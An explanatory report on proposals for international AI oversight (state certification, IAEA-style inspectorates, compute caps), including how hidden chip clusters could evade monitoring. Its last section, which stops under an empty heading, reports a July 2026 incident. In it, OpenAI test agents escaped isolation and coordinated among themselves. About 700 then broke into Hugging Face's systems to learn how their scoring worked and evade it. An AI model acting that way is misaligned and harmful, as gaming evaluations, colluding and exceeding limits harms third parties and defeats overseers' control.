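Iran argues that its safeguards agreement has no rules for wartime. In a statement carried by Iran's Mehr News, its mission in Vienna blames the interruption of inspections on the American and Israeli attacks and criticises the IAEA for not condemning them. The IAEA replies that a state cannot suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances.

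Iran's argument is somewhat persuasive where bombed buildings are unsafe to enter. It is much less persuasive for undamaged sites, and it does not explain why Iran has sent no report on its uranium. Iran may fear that such a report would be used as a target list. That fear would be understandable during a war, but without the report the agency cannot do its job. The Hürriyet Daily News article quotes the agency's conclusion that it cannot rule out diversion. The agency lacks the evidence to do so, but it has not found that Iran diverted the uranium to weapons.

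The Board took nearly fifteen months from the original finding to refer Iran to the Security Council a second time. In June 2026 it demanded information and access by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, but made no referral, as JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026) reports. It referred Iran on 9 September, by 23 votes to 3. China, Russia and Niger voted against, eight members abstained, and one could not vote because it had not paid its contributions.

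China and Russia lost that vote, but either can veto new sanctions on the Security Council. They had already called the referral politicised and without legal basis. Press TV's *Russia, China veto US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council* (2026) reports that on 17 September they vetoed an American draft to extend the work of a panel of experts on Iran. They could not stop the Council from discussing the referral on 27 October, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes, and the agenda passed by 11 votes to 2. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* describes the referral as largely symbolic.

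Britain, France and Germany restored the older sanctions in September 2025 through a procedure that negotiators of the 2015 deal had designed to get around a veto. If a participating government complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so a permanent member could veto continued relief but not the return of the sanctions. The sanctions are now formally in force, but Iran and two permanent members, China and Russia, reject them as invalid.

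Iran could still end its obligations altogether by leaving the NPT. Bills to do so are already before its parliament, and the chairman of the national security committee said on 23 November 2026 that parliament could pass one quickly if the country's leadership decided to withdraw, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Three months after giving notice, Iran would no longer have to admit inspectors under the treaty, and the agency might never establish what happened to the uranium.

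## A proposal to certify states instead of inspecting laboratories

The IAEA relies on international inspectors to find breaches and on the Security Council to punish them. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a system for AI that needs neither. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum safety standards and audit whether each government adequately regulates its own AI companies. It would certify the states that do, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products and chips with uncertified ones.

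The twelve authors came mostly from universities and research centres, but two worked for Microsoft, which the system would regulate. Their plan covers civilian AI, by which they mean all AI except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence.

### What a state would have to show

Auditors would check that a state has written the standards into law and that it can reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues leave the standards to later negotiation, but they sketch a licensing system that states might have to adopt:

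| What needs a licence | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | More than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) | Describe the data, hardware and training method in advance; assess the risks; prevent theft and misuse |
| A company that trains large models | An amount of computing still to be set | Show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules before |
| A data centre and its operator | More than 1,000 specialised chips | Account for chips bought; turn away unlicensed customers; report frontier training |

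A data centre at the threshold of 1,000 chips could reach the model threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. This assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is realistic for the chips that developers were buying in 2023. Crossing the threshold brings scrutiny but does not cap training.

A country too poor to run its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, while keeping the power to punish them. The organisation would not need a treaty, because the penalties would come from national trade laws. It could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private bodies.

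### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

The plan borrows from three existing systems in which one body assesses states and others act on its findings.

ICAO audits each member state's aviation authority, not its airlines. ICAO says it had audited 187 of its 193 members by January 2025. If a state lets an airline operate below the minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk, ICAO raises a "significant safety concern". It sends the details to all members, which each decide how to respond.

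ICAO's auditors visited Thailand in January 2015. China, Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from flying charters and new routes, Payload Asia reported. ICAO gave Thailand a public red flag on 18 June, after 572 findings, according to *ICAO Effective Implementation Score of Thailand increased to 65.07% after ICVM* (2019) by CAAT, the country's new aviation regulator. The government created CAAT in October 2015 by splitting up its old aviation department. In December the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lowered Thailand's rating after its own assessment. Thai airlines could keep their American routes but not add any, and Thai Airways had already dropped its last one, ch-aviation reported.

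ICAO lifted the red flag in October 2017 (Flight Safety Foundation, *ICAO Lifts Thailand’s Safety ‘Red Flag’*, 2017). The FAA did not restore Thailand's top rating until April 2025 (Shepardson, *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating*, 2025), so the American penalty outlasted ICAO's warning by seven and a half years. A state that satisfied the IAIO might also wait a long time for its trading partners to agree.

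The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, audits how well governments apply shipping treaties. The audits were voluntary when they began in 2006 and became a treaty obligation in 2016, according to IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme*. Port authorities impose the penalties and can detain ships or refuse them entry. They can also reward a good record. In 2010 the Marshall Islands joined a list of countries whose ships could qualify as low-risk in the ports of the Paris MoU, a group of mostly European maritime authorities, according to PortNews' *The Marshall Islands Registry included on Paris MOU list* (2010). To join, it had to complete an IMO audit and have a good record in the ports' own inspections. Low-risk ships face fewer inspections, so the listing helps a country attract shipowners to its register.

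The FATF has no founding treaty, but its lists can hurt countries that never joined it. It put Pakistan, a non-member, on its "grey list" in June 2018 for weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. Pakistan changed its laws, prosecuted more cases and left the list in October 2022. The FATF itself fined nobody. A listing hurts a country because foreign banks and regulators may check its transactions more closely or avoid its business.

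Trager and colleagues cite two figures as evidence that such systems work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, despite a vast increase in passengers. Aircraft also became much safer for technical reasons, so ICAO can claim only part of the improvement. Compliance with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This figure measures compliance with rules, and Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has declined.

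### A country without a licensing law

Suppose a country, Marenia, is home to Calder, a company that trains frontier models in a local data centre with 50,000 chips. Marenia has privacy and consumer laws but does not require a licence to train a model.

The IAIO's auditors would read Marenia's laws and ask officials what they could do if Calder's tests showed that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The officials would have to answer that they could ask Calder to delay the release but could not order a delay. The auditors could fail Marenia on that answer without seeing the model.

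Trager and colleagues do not give a timetable for what follows. If the IAIO copied ICAO, Marenia would agree to a plan to correct the problem and report on its progress. The IAIO could help draft a law and offer to monitor Calder until Marenia had trained its own staff. If Calder then threatened to move abroad and parliament rejected the bill, the IAIO would withdraw Marenia's certificate.

Certified states would now apply their own trade laws. They would bar Calder's chatbot and any Marenian car whose designers had used it, because the import rule covers any product with uncertified AI in its supply chain. A software firm in a certified country that had built a product on Calder's model would have to replace the model. Countries that make advanced chips would refuse to sell Calder more. Marenia's carmakers, who previously had no stake in the licensing bill, would have a strong reason to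 lobby for it.

Governments often hesitate to punish another state because they would lose trade. The IAIO could counter this by making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A government that kept buying from Calder would then risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues warn that this stricter version would be harder to launch and could collapse if a country with a large market left.

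The import ban would be hard to apply. An airport can turn away a plane, but a customs officer cannot see which AI model helped to design a car. The paper acknowledges that software is harder to control than goods. Even ships, which are large and carry papers, can evade such a system. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a growing number of ships that fly a country's flag without its knowledge and have no genuine certificates. Calder could disguise a model more easily, by altering a copy slightly and selling it under another name from a certified country.

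### Do the premises still hold?

The plan assumes that states want access to foreign markets, that a few states control the inputs to AI, and that an audit of a regulator reveals fewer secrets than an audit of a laboratory.

Thailand's ten years of effort support the assumption about markets, at least for a country that depends on foreign customers. A state that has already lost those customers has less reason to comply. ICAO (2025) reported nine unresolved safety concerns in six states at the end of 2024. One of those states was Russia, whose airlines many Western countries had already shut out over the invasion of Ukraine. The AI market may also be splitting into rival blocs, one around China and WAICO and the other around the American coalition Pax Silica. If each bloc certified its own members, a state that failed one bloc's audit could still trade with the other.

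Control of computing power is still concentrated in the United States, as the UN panel found. But the US government has not used this control consistently, or to reward good regulation. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips. This resembled the IAIO's export condition, although the tiers mainly reflected security ties. The Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, dropped the tier rule in May before companies had to comply, and reversed the H20 decision in July. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. Other governments could not rely on an export penalty that the main supplier might lift for money.

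Washington's export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 show that a government can try to restrict models as well as chips. Such controls work only while the developer keeps the model on its own computers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 for anyone to download, and no later export rule can recall those copies. Trager and colleagues noted that running a model takes far less computing power than training one. A chip embargo might therefore stop Marenia from building the next frontier model, but not from using a current one that is free to download. Chinese firms such as Huawei also make AI chips. The embargo would still hurt because China's developers remain short of advanced chips, but it will hurt less as Chinese production improves.

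The assumption about secrets has held up best. The network of testing institutes has shared methods more readily than findings about unreleased models, so governments evidently prefer to keep sensitive results within their own countries. Under the IAIO, national regulators would do the same, giving auditors only the information needed to judge the regulator.

The standards could still reveal some secrets. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the licensing threshold would need to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations, and explaining the change might alert rivals to the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could consider a standard that a government recommends without giving its technical reasons, much as the IAEA uses intelligence from states that do not reveal their sources. They admit that an unexplained standard would persuade fewer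 countries.

The plan is hardest to apply to the United States. The 2023 proposal presumed that leading AI states were starting to regulate, and expected licensing or something close to it within a few years. The United States still relies on voluntary testing agreements and has no federal licensing law for frontier models, so it would fail the same audit as Marenia. Other countries would then have to give up American models while still depending on American chips. Certification could hardly force the leading AI power to regulate its own developers, though it could stop a small country from becoming a haven for reckless ones.

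### Objections and the authors' replies

Powerful states might capture the IAIO and use it against competitors. Trager and colleagues would reserve some seats on its board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, because these countries might otherwise stay out. Other states, technical experts and civil society would hold seats too. Trager and colleagues recognise that the major powers disagree more about AI than about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by three of the group (Trager, Kreps and Harack), suggests starting with just a few major players. That would be quicker, but the founders would write the rules that later members had to accept.

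World trade law offers some protection, since it forbids arbitrary discrimination and disguised protectionism. The authors think the restrictions would probably be lawful if they reduced the risks and no milder measure would work. A country that disagreed could complain to the World Trade Organization, but its appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments. Since then, a government that loses a case has been able to stall the ruling by appealing.

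The plan also leaves out military AI. Trager and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that private firms lead the field, and estimate that American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, against $3 billion from the federal government. They add that arms control is slow and that civilian rules could influence military practice. These are good reasons to begin with civilian AI, but the exclusion creates a loophole. If Marenia's defence ministry took direct charge of Calder's most dangerous project, the project would leave the IAIO's remit, and outsiders might not learn which rules then applied. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that many of the countries it covered have exemptions for defence and national security, and that the rules in these areas often go unpublished.

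Finally, a state could pass the right law and barely enforce it. ICAO's results show how common this might be. At the end of 2024, its members met about 68% of its requirements on average, but only 57% of those on resolving known safety problems. Members also asked to postpone about 30% of ICAO's security audits between 2022 and 2024. Even a clean audit can be misleading. The Air Current reported that ICAO found no significant safety concern at the FAA while American lawmakers were criticising the agency's oversight of Boeing.

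Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO assess results as well as laws, as the FATF does when it rates countries on eleven outcomes. For money laundering, assessors can count prosecutions and confiscated assets. But a frontier AI regulator might license only three companies and never refuse one, and its record would look the same whether the companies were careful or the regulator was lax. To tell the difference, auditors would have to study how the regulator judged particular models, and closer study would expose more of the developers' secrets to them.

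## Proposals for an agency that inspects or limits AI training

If an international body certified states, each government would still oversee its own laboratories. Other proposals would let an international body check how companies train AI models or stop the largest training projects. Most of these proposals sort models by training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Inspectors could estimate training compute from the hardware before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

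### From a company blog post to the UN

Three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, popularised the comparison with the IAEA in a short post, *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023. They expected the world to eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human expert. They proposed that an international authority could inspect projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, order audits, test them against safety standards and restrict the release of their models. Projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The founders hoped that tracking computing power and electricity would make such oversight workable.

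OpenAI also suggested limiting how much the most advanced AI could improve each year, with the new organisation's backing. It opposed a ban on superintelligence, arguing that one would need "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. OpenAI was trying to build superintelligence itself, so it had an interest in favouring inspection over a ban.

*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that António Guterres supported the idea in June 2023, soon after the post appeared. The Pope also backed it. Governments then chose to create a scientific panel instead.

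Altman returned to the comparison at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi on 19 February 2026. Japan Today's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026) quotes him as saying that the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", able to respond quickly to changing circumstances. His emphasis had moved from inspection to coordination. He also thought early superintelligence could be only a couple of years away, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), whereas in 2023 he and his co-founders had thought AI might surpass experts in most fields within ten years.

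Such calls multiplied in September 2026, after AI systems under test had broken into outside networks. Altman backed slower development, which put him at odds with President Trump, who wanted to preserve America's lead over China, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* (2026). In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, argued that governments had managed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on global technical standards, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026) reports. The countries that Finland and Norway had brought together wanted mandatory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and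 an international agency to oversee frontier AI, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*.

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a narrower body. It would set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking skills and keep a register of serious incidents, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. They also wanted developers to keep such models off outside networks at first. The proposal would not cap training.

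Webindia123's *I love people more* (2026) reports that Altman has since proposed limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become, which would change as safety measures improved. The proposal resembles the yearly limit he suggested in 2023. The UN General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December. According to Biometric Update, the meeting is meant to build support for the 2027 Global Dialogue, not to negotiate an agency.

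### What inspectors could count

An AI inspector would have less direct evidence than a nuclear inspector, who can weigh plutonium, and would probably start with chips, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine essential to their production, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each civilian item under the main nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

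An agency could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Taiwan is not a UN member, but it already admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. Finding chips that companies have already sold would be harder.

Electricity use can help inspectors find large data centres. Nvidia's H100, the chip that many proposals use as a unit, draws up to 700 watts, and servers and cooling roughly double that. A data centre with 10,000 of them would need about 14 megawatts, as much as a small town. An inspector could see this demand in grid records but couldn't tell from it what the chips were calculating.

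To estimate training compute, an inspector multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed in use, and time. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is close to an H100's rated speed. Chips often wait for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of this on average:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

The data centre performs about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations in thirty days, or about 2.6 million seconds. It reaches 10²⁴ operations, the limit in several proposals, after 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

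The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material within one month. An AI inspector who visited this data centre once a month could miss ten training runs of 10²⁴ operations each. A developer can also use or copy a model as soon as training ends, whereas a state that diverts plutonium still has to turn it into weapon parts. To stop a forbidden run, an agency would therefore need continuous monitoring.

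Smaller clusters of chips take longer to train a model but are easier to hide. The times below assume the same speed and 40% utilisation, and the last column gives the judgement of Scher and colleagues.

| Chips | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Could authorities find the cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Yes; hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably |
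| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months | Perhaps with great difficulty |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | A challenge |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could pass 10²⁴ operations in a month, and even the limit's proponents are unsure that authorities would find it. Sales records, whistleblowers and interviews with technicians would improve the odds, but less so if the government itself is hiding the chips.

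Inspectors would also have to tell training from ordinary use, since many data centres run finished models for customers. Current training methods need chips to exchange data much faster than ordinary use does. An agency could therefore require slow connections between chips, which would hinder training but still let a company serve customers. It could also measure power and heat, or rerun a sample of a company's declared work to check whether the results matched.

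Belfield describes a way to check chips remotely. An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer may mean the chip is busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. The time a signal takes to travel can also show whether a chip is in the country where its owner says it is.

Much of this technology is not ready. A 2024 study by Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that chips with monitoring features that could resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress a year later. They therefore propose starting with on-site inspectors and switching off any chips that nobody can monitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six layers of verification, from security features in the chips to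 protection for whistleblowers, so that the system would not depend on any one of them.

### An agency that grows in stages

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would have three tasks modelled on the IAEA's: setting safety standards for frontier AI, monitoring and inspecting its development, and helping to spread its benefits. The agency would not try to prevent that development.

The agency would grow out of work that governments were already planning in 2024. National institutes would test new models, and their network would compare methods and share results. Summits would then turn good practice into common safeguards. Next, the agency would check whether companies had published what they had promised, and try out remote monitoring. In the last stage, inspectors would visit the largest data centres, where they might examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering.

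Belfield would support the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the export rules in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to states that met the agency's safeguards, and a state that failed to meet them could regain access by complying. Chips become outdated so quickly that a country could not rely on a stockpile for long. The agreement would begin with a register of chips, which at first would need reports from only six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft.

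Later events have weakened part of this plan. When Belfield wrote it in September 2024, an American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His later decision to let Nvidia sell chips to China is hard to reconcile with a rule that only states meeting safety standards may buy advanced chips. The testing institutes have not agreed on a set of safeguards for judging whether a state meets such standards.

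Belfield also thought the agency would probably start with American allies and without China, because of general hostility, China's objections to export controls and fears of espionage. Such an agency could reassure the allies about each other, but it would tell them little about Chinese developers, whom American politicians usually cite when they refuse to slow down.

### A cap first, an agency later

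In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposes a treaty, drafted with Akash Wasil, that would prohibit military and civilian AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers of systems trained with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations would have to show that they followed safeguards, which might include outside audits. The treaty would also ban human-level AI, however little computing it needed. Members would report where they kept large numbers of chips, practise halting a dangerous training run, and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper limit.

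Members of the treaty would only promise to negotiate in good faith about creating an inspection agency and about letting independent evaluators investigate within their borders. Until those talks succeeded, the treaty, like the Biological Weapons Convention, would have no inspectors. Members would report suspected violators to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto a response.

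If governments created the agency, it would enforce the cap and do its own research on controlling powerful AI. It could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The agency would be both the inspector and a leading laboratory, which might give it an interest in relaxing its own rules.

*Taking control* (2023), a related plan, called for the United States and Britain to cap AI training at home immediately, and for most of the major AI powers to sign a treaty within 12 months of Britain's summit in November 2023. Neither the United States nor Britain adopted a cap.

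The thresholds are also out of date. At the speed in the example above, a single modern chip passes 10²¹ operations in 29 days, so the lower limit could apply to a student who rented one for a month. The upper limit would forbid people to possess or use models that already exist. Belfield puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model was released in March 2023. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them.

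### A ban run by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit known for warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. Their draft agreement would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². People could keep using existing models, but retraining one would be limited to 10²³ operations. The restrictions might last for decades.

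Members of the proposed treaty would have 120 days to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Before a medium-sized training run, the developer would have to show all its code and data to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's inspectorate. Both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing.

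An Executive Council would govern the coalition, with the United States and China as its first members, and could act only if all its members agreed. In an emergency the inspectorate's director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The Executive Council could also amend the agreement for every party, so countries such as India or France could not vote on an amendment unless they had joined the Council. Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, by contrast, any party can block an amendment.

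A member could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. But the Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. The procedure would therefore be weakest against the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect each to watch the other with its own satellites and intelligence services.

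If sanctions and diplomacy failed, any member with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the attack afterwards. This clause would let members bypass the vetoes, but it is also the most dangerous part of the draft, because an attack on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power, even if that power had promised not to retaliate.

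Before leaving, a country would have to give 12 months' notice (the NPT requires three) and remove or disable its large computing clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT.

| | Belfield | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Share benefits, set safeguards, monitor them | Ban the largest systems; create an agency later | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe |
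| Thresholds | About 10²⁶ operations for closer scrutiny, rising over time | Ban above 10²⁴; regulation above 10²¹ | Ban above 10²⁴; approval and monitoring above 10²² |
| Access | Published documents, then remote checks, then visits to the largest data centres | States report their own hardware; outside access left to negotiation | Continuous monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s; code and data for medium-sized runs |
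| Decision rule | No voting rule; standards grow out of cooperation | Yearly conference of members; later, the agency adjusts the limits | Consensus of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China |
| Penalties | No large purchases of advanced chips | National enforcement; reports to the Security Council | Sanctions, loss of hardware and, as a last resort, force |

### Where AI differs from uranium

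Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the technology's spread was hard to control. Belfield argues that inspectors should monitor training, which needs enormous and expensive facilities, as uranium enrichment does. This is a good answer for models not yet trained, but it does nothing about those already in circulation, which are easy to copy.

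Even a model that stays on its developer's computers is hard to restrict precisely. When the United States limited foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company could not check users' nationality in real time and switched both off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update.

Another difficulty is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then train it in under three weeks. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

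Miotti would respond by lowering the limits over time. Each reduction would bring smaller machines under control, eventually including home computers. To avoid this, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better general training methods and more efficient AI chips. Inspectors could interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers. A large agency could probably keep track of that many people, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and someone with a new idea may need only a few colleagues and ordinary computers to develop it. Belfield concedes that his plan would make much less sense if algorithms improved a great deal.

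AI capability is also harder to measure than nuclear material. A laboratory can determine how much uranium-235 a sample contains, and the IAEA can estimate how many kilograms a bomb needs. Training compute is a rougher guide to what a model can do, since two models trained with the same amount can differ in their data and methods. A user can also get better answers from some finished models by letting them calculate for longer. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. They would test models trained below the compute limit and lower the limit if the results were worrying.

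Belfield uses training compute to decide which models to examine more closely, and it works fairly well for that purpose. If the threshold is somewhat wrong, a harmless model gets an unnecessary review or a risky one misses an early check. A ban needs a much more accurate threshold, because an error could outlaw useful models or permit a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and describe their own numbers as guesses.

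Private companies hold most of the secrets of frontier AI and have reason to resist inspection. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Belfield proposes that inspectors visit only the largest data centres, where they might just check that the remote monitoring still worked. The IAEA offers some encouragement, since its staff must keep commercial secrets and can face criminal penalties for leaking them.

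Scher and colleagues ask for much more access. Inspectors would examine code and data under supervision and could not take storage devices away. Yet their draft requires the inspectorate to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. A developer in France or South Korea could reasonably fear that its methods would reach the governments of its main competitors. The draft does not resolve this conflict between protecting secrets and meeting the two powers' demand for independent checks.

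Governments also disagree about the danger. When they founded the IAEA, they had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Belfield argues that the leading states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests will supply evidence about how serious the threat is. There is more evidence now than when he wrote, but governments still disagree. Trump rejected a broad slowdown in September 2026. In October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report.

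Scher and colleagues recognise that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they sketch one hypothetical path towards that agreement. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration on responsible AI development, and later add secure communication channels, yearly exchanges of information about their most consequential systems, and advance notice of very large training runs. These steps would be useful even to governments that thought extinction very unlikely, because each country would be less likely to mistake the other's AI progress for preparation for an attack.

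Finally, an inspectorate takes years to build. The IAEA began work in 1957 but had no standard agreement for full inspections until the early 1970s. An AI agency founded in 2027 that took as long would have its inspection rules in about 2040, more than a decade after Altman expects early superintelligence. But the former OECD official argues in the IPS Journal article that governments can act quickly in a crisis, as when they founded the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and the FATF in 1989. Neither organisation sends inspectors into private factories, so these examples are better evidence that a coordinating body can start quickly than that an inspectorate can.

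Parts of an inspectorate could still be ready sooner. Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate the large data centres within days or weeks, though moving scattered chips into monitored buildings would take longer. Inspectors can also start work before better monitoring technology exists, if governments let them in.

### Several bodies, or a ban

Some critics doubt that governments will create a single agency. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* predicted in 2024 that several institutions with different functions would emerge instead. That has been right so far, since the scientific panel, the testing network and the two treaties all deal with AI and none of them controls the others. But none of them provides a right to enter a data centre without permission, so governments that wanted inspections would still have to give some institution that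 right.

Scher and colleagues also object to ordinary inspection because inspectors need a standard to apply, and nobody, including regulators and any future standards body, knows how to make superintelligence safe. A nuclear inspector can confirm that uranium is still in a power station, but an AI inspector could confirm that a developer had followed every agreed procedure and still not know whether the resulting system would obey anyone. They therefore want governments to prohibit superintelligence until researchers have a long record of solving such problems. They cite a statement, signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025, that called for a ban until there was broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support.

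They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey measures opinion, and there is no past experience with superintelligence to check it against. The argument about standards is stronger because it doesn't depend on a particular probability. It also fits the UN panel's finding that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

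OpenAI warned in 2023 that a ban would need global surveillance, and this has proved at least partly right. The most detailed draft of such a ban would track chips, require approval for medium-sized training runs and monitor where some researchers work. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already have many such powers, and that the present course could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. If it is decades away, the world would accept the surveillance and give up the benefits of better AI long before it needed to.

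Altman's latest proposal falls between inspection and prohibition, because it would let AI advance as safety measures improved. To apply it, an agency would need reliable ways to measure how far a system exceeded human ability and to judge whether the safeguards were good enough for the next step, and neither exists yet. A register of advanced chips would be easier to create. Belfield includes tracking chips among the first steps, as do Scher and colleagues. Governments could therefore start a register before deciding whether they wanted an inspectorate or a ban.

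## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: who could investigate

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No AI inspectorate existed, so OpenAI decided which outsiders could investigate and what they could see.

### From a hacking test to a real attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove it has broken in. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It had also meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

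About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

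Many of the agents had impossible tasks, as the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the prescribed way. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to get around.

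Between 11 and 13 July the agents used login details that other people had left exposed online, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run commands on its production systems. OpenAI reports that they also downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

### How the companies found out

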